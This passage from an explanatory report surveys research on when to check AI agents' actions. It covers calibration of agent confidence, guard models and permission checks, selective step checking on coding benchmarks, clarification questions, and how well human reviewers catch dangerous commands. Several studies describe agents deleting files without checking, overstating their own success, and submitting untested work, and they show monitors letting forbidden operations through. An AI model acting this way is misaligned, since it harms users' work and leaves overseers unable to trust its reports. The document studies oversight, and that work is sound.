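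The larger limitation is that the checker detects only invalid commands. The command to delete the old code branches is unauthorized, but it would pass because it has correct syntax, an installed program and accepted options. A program that looks for unmerged work could catch the deletion, but someone has to anticipate the hazard and write that program. Althoubi also assumes that nobody is trying to evade the check. Only 42 of the commands Althoubi tested came from a real model, and all were valid, so the planted errors may not resemble those real agents make.

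The way an agent expresses an action also affects what a program can check. Althoubi tested 640 code edits, some of which identified the code to replace by its line numbers. When the file had shifted by one line, 99.1% of the line-number edits corrupted it without an error message. Edits that quoted the old code exactly never did this, because the edit stops if the quoted text doesn't match.

### The agent's own confidence

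An agent may have information that a rule lacks, such as which facts it never verified. It can report its confidence in only a few words, but these reports are usually overconfident.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models from late 2025 the same 100 programming tasks. For each solution, a separate agent built on the model that wrote it then estimated the chance that it was correct.

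| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing would score 0.5. Estimates that are too high can still be useful if they are lower for failures than for successes, but here they were barely lower. Rankings were slightly better when the agent made its estimate before work started, although the differences were not statistically significant.

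Kaddour and colleagues got better estimates by telling the agent to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work was correct. The share of failures that received an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%, while the cost per estimate rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

These estimates concern success, which isn't the same as safety. An agent can complete its task and delete a colleague's work along the way, and most failed tasks probably hurt nobody. Other studies give little reason to expect agents to judge themselves well. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools such as web search systematically make agents overconfident. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*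 (2026) is more favorable, and concludes that such scores are useful for ranking but need correcting before anyone reads them as probabilities.

### A second model, or the same model asked separately

A separate model can read the user's request and the agent's record before scoring an action's risk, which adds a short delay. Even a second copy of the agent's own model can help, because when reviewing an action, models identify risks that they disregard while working.

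*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap with 328 risky situations. In one, the user's disk is nearly full and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. The researchers turned each situation into three tests.

| Test | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Does the model call the action risky when it reads a general description? | Above 98% |
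| Does it call the action risky when it reads the actual record? | 78.2% |
| Does it act safely when it is the agent in that situation? | 13.3% |

Tang and colleagues then had a second copy of the model review each proposed action, using a general description of the situation. If the reviewer found a risk, the agent had to propose something else. On average across eight models, the share of situations handled safely rose from 14% to 69%. With safety guidelines in the prompt and no reviewer, it was 45%. The reviewer had little effect on the agents' helpfulness. The researchers varied the number of rounds of criticism for only one model, and a single round provided most of the gain.

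The 78.2% measures only sensitivity, because all 328 situations were risky. The 13.3% is probably lower than it would be in ordinary work, because Tang and colleagues picked situations in which agents had already gone wrong. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the exact gaps may differ now. A reviewer built on the same model is also likely to miss the same risks as the agent.

Small models trained for this job are cheaper to run. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained one on pairs of safe and unsafe actions that followed the same history, so that it couldn't just learn to flag certain tools as unsafe. Its accuracy on single actions averaged 84.8% over two test sets, compared with 81.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but it scored 95.7% on one set and 73.8% on the other. The paper also found that some existing guard models block too many safe actions while others miss too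 many unsafe ones. In *OSGuard* (2026), no guard model scored above 0.48 (macro-F1) on runs to which the researchers had added risks. A team therefore can't rely on a published accuracy figure for its own agent, and the same caution applies to gates trained for coding agents (see "Does checking a few steps work as well as checking them all?").

### The same operation with and without permission

A model can understand a command perfectly and still misjudge it, because permission is not part of the command. An assistant may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is in force, but not after the manager withdraws it. Similarly, deleting shared code branches is fine if their owners agreed to it yesterday. The command has the same text and the same effect on the server with or without that agreement, so a trigger based on the command alone has to give both cases the same score, even though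 p is near zero with the agreement and high without it.

In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test in which each scenario combines one operation with four sets of evidence about permission, two that allow it and two that forbid it. Three security experts labeled every case. The researchers then ran eight guardrails, which approve or block actions, on 80 cases where the operation was allowed and 80 where it was forbidden.

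| Guardrail | Forbidden operations let through | Lawful operations let through |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 80 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 |

Two guardrails made no errors, so models can tell whether an operation is permitted when they have the policy and the evidence. Qwen3Guard, which Jing and colleagues included for comparison, looks for unsafe content and doesn't take a custom policy. An unauthorized refund contains no unsafe content, so Qwen3Guard let nearly everything through. PolicyGuard let through forbidden and permitted operations about equally often, so it is useless for checking permission.

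A perfect score on this test did not guarantee good results on others. On 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control systems, Qwen3.5-27B made only 11 errors, but Safeguard wrongly refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests. The permissions in that test were formal rules, so ordinary software supplied the correct answers. A team needs a model mainly when permission exists only in ordinary language, such as in an email.

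A team that counts only blocked operations can also mistake a malfunctioning guardrail for an accurate one. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured report with supporting evidence, the guardrail blocked every forbidden operation but allowed only 10 of the 80 lawful ones. In 125 of the 160 cases, the software couldn't read the report and blocked the operation by default. Forcing the model to write in a valid format raised the number of lawful operations allowed to 71. No forbidden operations got through in that run, but up to 6 did in later runs.

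### Finding the important decisions in a long record

Some risks are hard to see in any single action. For example, dropping incomplete records early in an analysis may change the conclusion many steps later. To catch such risks, a monitor has to read the whole log of the agent's actions and pick out the decisions that a person should confirm. This uses far more compute than the other signals, so it suits occasional reviews better than a trigger that runs on every action.

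*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to a decision the agent had made. The models read the record up to the objection, about 54,000 tokens (word fragments) on average, and had to name the decision and cite evidence for it. They cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. For three of the models, this rate averaged 67% in the shortest third of the records and 42% in the longest third.

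Those sessions all contained a decision worth raising. In another test, Sun and colleagues mixed 50 of them with 50 sessions that had no such decision. They also tried a program that groups the evidence by activity before the model reads it.

| Model | Caught (raw record) | False alarms (raw record) | Caught (grouped) | False alarms (grouped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
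| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

With the raw record, all three models flagged the harmless sessions almost as often as the others. Grouping helped, most of all for GLM-5.3. But if 1% of sessions contained such a decision, still only 3.3% of the sessions GLM-5.3 flagged would contain one. Even with grouping, the models failed to identify the decision properly in 55 to 59 of the 100 sessions. The necessary evidence was in the input every time they failed, so their main difficulty was judgment. A user's objection isn't proof of harm, so a monitor might do better or worse than this at finding dangerous actions.

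### Turning a score into a decision

Whichever signal a team uses, it still has to decide which scores lead to a check. C. K. Chow gave a rule for this in 1970, ten years before Pauker and Kassirer's paper on testing. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for two classes. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1 and declining to decide costs c, which is less than 0.5. The best rule is then:

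- Treat the action as harmless if p is below c.
- Treat it as harmful if p is above 1 − c.
- Otherwise decline to decide (the *reject option*).

For an agent, declining means sending the action for a check. Pauker and Kassirer's formulas give the same two thresholds if both errors have a loss of 1 and the check is always right.

Computer scientists call the general approach *selective classification*. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases that the system decides by itself, and risk as the average loss on those cases. In agent oversight, coverage is the share of actions that run unchecked. If each harmful action counts as a loss of 1, risk is the share of unchecked actions that are harmful, which doctors would call the miss rate. An invented score for 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, might give this curve:

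| Coverage | Actions checked | Harmful actions unchecked | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 0.100% |
| 99% | 100 | 4 | 0.040% |
| 95% | 500 | 2 | 0.021% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 1 | 0.013% |

The first 100 checks reach six harmful actions, the next 400 reach two, and the next 1,500 reach one. With a useless score, the risk would stay at about 0.1% however many actions were checked. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves that the best rule for any given coverage accepts the cases with the lowest risk. The curve therefore depends only on how well the score ranks the actions, and a team with a fixed number of checks can use them on the highest-scoring actions.

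A score must be a real probability, not just a good ranking, before a team can compare it with thresholds such as 0.67% and 11.8%. A score is *calibrated* if about 5% of the actions that score 5% turn out to be harmful, and likewise for every other value. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bands and averages the gap between the stated and observed frequencies, weighting each band by its number of predictions. A useful score must also distinguish riskier actions from safer ones. If 0.1% of actions are harmful, giving every action a score of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the team choose which ones to check.

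### How overconfidence lets actions through

Suppose an agent ranks its deletions correctly by risk, but the chance of harm it states for each is one-sixth of the true chance. With the figures from the deletion example, the five-minute check is worthwhile when the true chance of harm is between 0.67% and 11.8%.

| True p | Stated p | Best choice | Choice based on stated p | Extra expected loss (minutes) |
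|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.08% | Run | Run | 0 |
| 3% | 0.5% | Check | Run | 21.0 |
| 5% | 0.83% | Check | Check | 0 |
| 20% | 3.3% | Block | Check | 9.8 |

Overconfidence causes the system to skip the check on every deletion whose true probability of harm is between 0.67% and 4.0%. At 3%, running the command unchecked has an expected loss of 30 minutes, compared with 9 for checking it. The system also checks some deletions that it would otherwise block, and the check misses one harmful deletion in ten. Errors in unchecked deletions are harder to notice because nobody examines them.

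A team can correct the scores by comparing past scores with actual outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues used a standard statistical correction to reduce the calibration error of the success estimates for GPT-5.2 Codex from 0.42 to 0.01. But this kind of correction doesn't change the order of the estimates, which separated successes from failures barely better than chance, so most of the corrected estimates must lie close to the average success rate of 35%. Correction is also difficult when harm is rare. If each action has a 0.5% chance of causing harm, a team would have to follow up about 2,000 actions to see ten harmful ones.

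Calibrated scores for single steps don't give the risk of a whole task either. If each of 100 steps has a 0.1% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful step is 9.5% if the steps are independent, but only 0.1% if harmful steps always occur together in the same runs. Lin and colleagues found that errors within a run are related. They also found that averaging over all steps can hide overconfidence that appears only late in a run, so a team should measure calibration separately for early and late steps.

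## Does checking a few steps work as well as checking them all?

A score that ranks an agent's actions imperfectly can still be a good trigger if the checks it leaves out would have changed little. Researchers can test this by running the same agent on the same tasks with no checks, with a check at every step, and with checks only where the trigger fires. In the best experiment of this kind, on coding agents, selective checking did at least as well as checking every step and cost much less. However, the researchers measured whether the agent finished its task, not whether it did damage along the way.

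### A small model that decides when to compare alternatives

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model as the trigger. At each step, the coding agent proposes an action, and the small model rates its suitability as the next step from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold, the agent runs the action. Otherwise, the agent generates alternatives, the small model scores them, and the agent runs the action with the highest score. This check can therefore replace a weak action with a better one, whereas the check in the deletion example could only allow or block an action.

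To train the small model, the researchers started from 500 successful runs by two stronger models. At each step, they sampled five possible next actions from weak and strong models, ran them, and had GPT-5.6 score them based on the results. The small model learned to predict those scores without seeing the results. The most successful version writes a checklist for the proposed action, then scores the action against it.

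The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. An agent resolves an issue if its changes pass the project's tests. Costs in the table are relative to the cost of running the same agent without checks.

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: resolved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: resolved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00 | 72.60% ± 0.53 | 1.00 |
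| Three complete runs, agent's own model picks one | 75.85% ± 0.87 | 3.50 | 74.30% ± 0.58 | 4.19 |
| Every step, agent's own model compares | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35 | 72.67% ± 0.90 | 3.99 |
| Every step, untrained small model compares | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 2.26 | 72.53% ± 0.70 | 2.03 |
| Selected steps, trained small model | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09 | 74.27% ± 1.01 | 1.13 |

The trigger fired on 3.43% of the MiniMax agent's steps and 3.59% of the DeepSeek agent's, or about one and a half steps per issue.

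Selective checking resolved only slightly more issues than no checking. For MiniMax, the gain of 1.73 percentage points is eight or nine issues out of 500, and the agent's results vary by several issues between runs. If the ± figures are standard deviations over three runs, the gain is about 1.8 times its standard error for MiniMax and 2.5 times for DeepSeek, so neither result is conclusive alone. Three other versions of the trigger, one of them untrained, also beat the unchecked agent on both models, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Selective checking also resolved at least as many issues as checking every step, for between about a quarter and just over half of the cost. This result is more reliable because it holds even if the gain over no checking is due to chance.

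The DeepSeek result is a fairer test than the MiniMax result. Zou and colleagues chose the MiniMax thresholds using 202 of the same 500 issues, but they used a threshold of 0.2 for DeepSeek without tuning it separately for each version. The small model also was not trained on any of DeepSeek's actions.

Zou and colleagues assume that the small model costs nothing to run, although it reads the history and scores an action at every step, and the best version needs two calls per score. If scoring a step cost 5% of what the agent spends on that step, the MiniMax cost would be about 1.14 instead of 1.09, and the overhead would increase by more than half.

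Another version of the trigger fired on 0.45% of the MiniMax agent's steps, or about 106 steps across all 500 issues, and the agent resolved 76.93% of the issues. Those 106 comparisons would have had to turn about seven failures into successes. They could have done so if they came at decisive steps, but a difference of seven issues could also be chance.

### How checking every step can fail to help

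With a perfect judge, comparing alternatives would never lower the chance of success, because the agent's first proposal is always one of the options. But real judges make mistakes, and on a routine step the alternatives are about equally good, so choosing between them gains little and carries a small risk of replacing a sound action with a bad one.

As an invented example, suppose that a comparison at the one decisive step raises the chance of success by 3 percentage points, and that each needless comparison has a 1 in 1,000 chance of derailing the task. Checking the other 45 steps as well would lose about 4.4 points, more than the 3 gained at the decisive step.

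Zou and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied the threshold on 202 issues with especially variable outcomes. One trained version resolved 72.28% of them when it checked 0.47% of steps, but only 67.16% when it checked every step. The agent alone resolved 68.48%, with a spread of 3.5 points, so the drop below that level may be noise. The decline may have occurred because the small model learned from actions that differed a lot, while the alternatives one agent generates for itself often differ only slightly.

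Even a capable judge can choose badly. In an example from the training method, a program had to recognize the web addresses of one type of code repository. A judge that saw the output of each candidate action preferred an edit that fixed the reported addresses but would have rejected valid addresses of another type. When given a checklist of behavior to preserve, the judge instead chose to rerun the reported cases before editing anything.

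Checking can also disturb how an agent works. When the researchers told the MiniMax agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked it to vary them, its success rate fell to 70.2% with three proposals and 69.2% with five. The agent finished in fewer steps, but it departed most from its usual routine when it would normally move from exploring the code to fixing it.

Which steps are checked may matter more than how many. In a pilot with MiniMax, the researchers used another model to label the phase of work at each step, then compared five candidate actions only in certain phases.

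| Steps checked | Share of steps | Resolved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Fixing it | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Closing steps | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Checking closing steps, in which the agent declares the work finished, gave the best result for the lowest cost, while checking at fixed intervals was slightly worse than not checking at all. But each policy was run only once, and the eight-issue gap between checking closing steps and checking every fifth step is about the size of the spread between runs. The costs also exclude the model that labeled the phases. The pilot was a good reason to build a trigger, but it doesn't establish that closing steps are the right ones to check.

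In four runs on one issue, the agent found a working fix and confirmed it with local tests. In two of those runs, it then discarded changes to a generated file that the fix needed while cleaning up, and submitted a version it had never tested. A check on every fifth step would have caught this mistake only if it happened to fall on a checked step.

Checking every step could still pay for itself if better choices made runs much shorter. The paper's cost formula shows how much shorter they would have to be:

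Cost = (1 − z) × {x[1 + αc(n − 1)] + y[1 + c(n − 1)] + c(x + βy)}

Here x and y are what the agent normally spends on reading and writing, n is the number of candidate actions, and c is the share of steps checked. α is the price of rereading text as a fraction of the full price, βy is the cost of the judge's writing, and z is the fraction by which the run gets shorter. With x = 4, y = 1, n = 3, α = 0.2 and β = 2, a normal run costs 5. Checking every step costs 14.6 before any shortening, so runs would have to be 66% shorter to break even. Checking 5% of steps costs 5.48, so runs would have to be only 9% shorter. The largest reductions in the main experiment were 17% for MiniMax and 19% for DeepSeek.

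### Asking the user only when the answer could change the action

An agent can also check an action by asking the user what they want. Dong and colleagues decide when to ask by calculating the value of information (see "When is a check worth what it costs?"), with a language model supplying the estimates:

1. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might mean, and the program finds the action with the highest expected utility.
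2. The model proposes a few questions that have a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, the model predicts how the user would answer under each possible meaning. This gives a probability for each answer.
4. For each answer, the model re-estimates the probabilities from step 1 as if the user had already given that answer, and the program finds the best action again.
5. From these results, the program works out each question's value of information and subtracts the question's cost. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive one.

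The user sees only the question that wins in step 5. The model simulates all the other conversations.

Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-information method on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent had to guess an animal from a list of 100, diagnose one of 15 diseases using real conversations between doctors and patients, predict which of three flights a user would choose, or buy a product online from a request with some details removed. They compared the method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The method matched or exceeded the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

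The method's main advantage is that it adjusts to the stakes. A correct animal guess was worth 1 and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. In one animal game, the method stopped after eight questions at 55% confidence, because the value of another question did not exceed the penalty for asking it. In one medical case, a confidence threshold would have stopped the questions once confidence passed 90% and given the wrong diagnosis. The method continued and reached the correct diagnosis four questions later.

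The method did less well when questions were expensive. The next table gives Gemini's scores on the animal and medical tasks combined.

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

The agent would have done better never to ask when the cost was 0.20. An ideal reasoner wouldn't, on average, do worse by asking, so Gemini probably overestimated what its questions were worth. GPT-4.1 hardly reacted to the cost either. Its average number of questions about an animal fell only from 11.8 to 11.5 when the cost per question rose from 0.01 to 0.05. This is a concern for oversight, where the cost of asking a busy person is usually high.

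The experimenters also supplied the two numbers that are hardest to find in practice, the value of a correct answer and the penalty for asking a question. The method needs no tuned threshold, but a team using it would have to quantify what is at stake instead, which clinicians found difficult even for tuberculosis. A wrong guess or diagnosis in these tests earned nothing but also lost nothing, so the tests had no equivalent of the 1,000 minutes lost to a bad deletion.

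### Acting first and being corrected

These calculations treat the action as the end of the conversation. In practice, a user who sees a wrong result often objects, so acting is also a way to find out what the user wants. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include this in a method called REVOIR. In simplified form, it compares two quantities:

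Value of asking = expected value of acting after the user's answer − cost of the question and answer

Value of acting = expected reward now + chance of a correction × (expected reward after the correction − cost of the correction)

The agent asks only when the first is larger. As a shortcut, REVOIR sets the chance of a correction to 1 minus the probability of the user's most likely meaning.

Suppose a colleague is certain to notice a wrong deletion of the code branch and can restore it in 30 minutes. If the chance of harm is 5%, acting without asking loses 1.5 minutes on average, which is less than the five minutes a question takes. If nobody can restore the branch and redoing the work takes 1,000 minutes, the average loss is 50 minutes. Fixing a mistake afterwards can therefore replace asking first only when somebody notices the mistake and can undo it quickly.

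One test used ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in a film that exists in several versions. A simulated user answered questions from the agent and, in one variant, could correct the agent's final answer. A model then scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The table shows results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with REVOIR and the information-gain method at their highest word limits.

| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Questions and corrections, if the user can correct it | Score with corrections |
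|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 3.9 | 0.56 |
| Same method, but maximizing information gain | 9.1 | 10.2 | 0.56 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| Model decides for itself | 3.8 | 5.1 | 0.57 |

Only REVOIR took up less of the user's attention when corrections were possible. The scores barely differ, so with this model, allowing corrections reduced interruptions but didn't improve the answers. At REVOIR's tightest word limit, that benefit disappeared, and the total rose from 1.9 to 2.2.

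In the second test, an agent planned cooking tasks for a simulated user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, practically the same share as an agent that always asked, but it asked only one-eleventh as many questions. When the researchers also gave it examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59%, about six percentage points more than always asking.

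When the researchers raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort instead of using REVOIR's calculation, the model asked very few questions and its answers did not consistently improve. But questions aren't always necessary. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher by answering immediately than with any method that asked questions, apparently because it listed the answers for several versions of the film and the scoring did not penalize length. An agent can sometimes avoid a question in a similar way, for example by archiving old code branches instead of deleting them.

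Simulated users may object more often than real ones. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read some of the conversations and judge 89 final answers. The simulated user had rejected 18 of these answers, and the people rejected 15. They agreed on 72 answers, but the people would have accepted 10 that the simulated user had rejected, and they rejected 7 that it had accepted. If a real user also accepted those 7, an agent that relies on corrections would receive none for them.

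### Can agents tell which facts matter?

With a value-of-information calculation, an agent can choose only among the questions it thinks of. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that tests whether agents think of the right ones. It contains 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent has incomplete records, and an operator, usually simulated, knows facts about the day that the records lack.

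Because these are optimization problems, a program can calculate how much each hidden fact matters. For every possible plan, it takes the larger of two losses, one if the fact is true and one if it is false. The fact's *regret* is the smallest of these larger losses across all plans. If one plan is best in both cases, the regret is zero and asking about the fact doesn't help.

The benchmark also includes "twins", which are similar facts with zero regret. In one task, vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40, but only the first deadline changes the best plan. An agent that thinks through its plan should ask only about that deadline.

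| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the agents received every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were unworkable, so missing information caused most of the failures. The agents learned relevant facts only slightly more often than twins. On 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins, so asking more questions did not make up for asking about the wrong things.

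The operator answers only questions about specific objects. A real dispatcher could answer "is anything different today?", so the benchmark may make important facts harder to find than they usually are. Each model also attempted each task only once.

After up to two rejections and revisions, the share of unworkable plans fell to between 42% and 58%. GLM-5.3 Flash's share fell from 98% to 58%, although it had asked almost no questions. Someone who looked only at final plans would overestimate how well it asks questions. If the first plan had included an irreversible action, the improvement would have come too late.

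Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated operator's replies. REVOIR's simulated users explain what they meant whenever they correct an answer. If real users often say only that something is wrong, an agent learns less from them by acting first than it does from REVOIR's simulated users.

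Agents can also check too much. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), models could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it. Not testing was the best choice in 32 of 74 scenarios, but Gemini tested in 26 of those and Sonnet in 29. Of the 108 unnecessary tests across all the models, 61 would have had no value even if they were free. Because agents can miss important questions in one setting and run useless tests in another, they shouldn't be left to decide by instinct when to check.

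### Would selective checking work as well against rare, severe harm?

The experiments support selective checking as a way to complete more tasks, or to interrupt users less, for a given cost. They provide much less evidence about safety, because rare harm hardly affects an average. If a coding agent destroyed somebody's work once in 10,000 tasks, a 500-task test would have a 95% chance of including no such case. SWE-bench Verified wouldn't count the damage even if it happened, because an agent that resolves the issue gets full credit whatever else it does.

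A trigger built to improve success may also select the wrong actions to check. The instructions for SWE-VERIFIER's small model favor safe, non-destructive actions, but the score combines safety with usefulness. A deletion that helps complete the task but destroys a colleague's work could therefore score well enough to run without a check.

The best share of steps to check also depends on the stakes. In the coding experiment, skipping a check could at worst cause one failed issue. More serious mistakes lower the threshold for checking, so the 3% to 4% of steps that worked well for SWE-VERIFIER isn't a guide to how many an overseer should check to prevent severe harm.

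*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) measured a kind of harm in agents that store information and must decide whether to verify it before acting on it. Choosing checks by their value of information cost 38.3% less than verifying everything. The measured harm rate was zero at the checking stage but 7.03% across the whole process, so safe results at that stage did not make the whole system safe. An experiment that can measure a 7% harm rate may also be much too small to detect a disaster that happens once in 10,000 tasks.

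## How well do people review the actions they are sent?

Anthropic found that people stopped a dangerous command that appeared in a permission prompt 13.6% of the time. In the deletion example, the five-minute check catches 90% of the harmful deletions, but that figure was invented.

The company published the experiment in August 2026, when it made an automatic classifier replace most permission prompts in Claude Code by default. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The classifier judged the same commands.

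| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Adding the person's verdict would have raised that only to 89.6%, because people stopped just 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. People also blocked a smaller share as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

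Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad approval had no real consequences for them, and they might take more care with their own code. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the results describe the group rather than individual reviewers. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment, so both specificities are unknown. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly a selection effect, since the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, these problems seem unlikely to have turned a true rate of 90% into 13.6%.

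Real sessions provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model check sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The check was for harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, in cases where the user hadn't explicitly asked for the action. Such harm appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

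### The deletion example with a realistic reviewer

At p = 1%, the value of the five-minute check depends on the reviewer's sensitivity as follows, if specificity stays at 95%.

| Sensitivity | Value of the check (minutes) | Value minus 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (original figure) | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 17% (early in a session) | 0.7 | −4.3 |
| 13.6% (average) | 0.4 | −4.6 |
| 5% (after 50 prompts) | 0 | −5.0 |

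So the reviewer has to catch about 60% of harmful deletions for the check to be worth doing. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the check isn't worthwhile at any other value of p either. The lower threshold is 4.4%, which is above the upper threshold of 1.6%, so there is no range of p in which checking beats both running and blocking. Even at the best value of p, about 2%, the check is worth only 1.7 minutes.

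In the last row, the reviewer refuses harmful and harmless deletions equally often, so a refusal doesn't help tell them apart. Real reviewers may come close to this. After 50 prompts, the testers refused 5% of dangerous commands, and Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all the commands they are asked about. These are different groups doing different work, but the small gap between the two rates suggests that reviewers barely distinguish dangerous commands from others.

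A glance at a prompt takes much less than five minutes. If it takes ten seconds, it is worth doing at p = 1%, where a sensitivity of 13.6% justifies about 22 seconds of review. But most commands are far safer than a bulk deletion. At p = 0.1%, a refusal raises the estimated chance of harm only to 0.3%. Blocking makes sense only from 2.0%, so the ten seconds are wasted.

A weak reviewer does the most damage when it can approve actions that a better check has flagged. The small model in the cascade example flags 95 of 100 harmful deletions. If a person reviews each flag and stops only 13.6% of these deletions, 82 of the 95 still run. The team would do much better to block everything the small model flags. The estimate of 82 assumes that people review flagged commands no better than ordinary ones. That may be too pessimistic, because harmful commands are more common among those flagged, and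 people spot them more easily when they are common.

### Why do people reject plans and approve commands?

The same users who approve 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely, which is probably part of the explanation. A plan is written in ordinary language and arrives once, at a natural pause, and the user is the best judge of whether it is what they wanted. Permission prompts interrupt other work, and the user may have to look up what the code does before deciding.

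The two rates don't measure attention directly, though. People reject a plan for many reasons besides danger, such as wanting a different design, so they should reject far more plans than commands.

People's settings are stronger evidence of impatience. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. For 5% of users the rule covered every command, and for another 43% it covered a whole programming language, which has practically the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. A check that people turn off catches nothing, so the number of prompts affects safety even if each prompt would be worth answering on its own.

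### Alarms that nurses and doctors stop answering

Hospitals had this problem decades before coding agents did. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients. Drew says in an interview, *Staggering Number of Hospital Monitors Leads to Alarm Fatigue*, that there were more than 2.5 million alarms in one month across 77 beds. Each bed had about 187 audible alarms a day. The team analyzed nearly 13,000 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88% were false.

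Christopher Bonafide's group collected 551 hours of video of 38 nurses in a children's hospital to study how they respond to alarms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 required action, or one in 235. The typical response took 10.4 minutes. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* adds that response times rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift. If that increase compounds, a nurse takes about three times as long to respond after eight hours as at the start.

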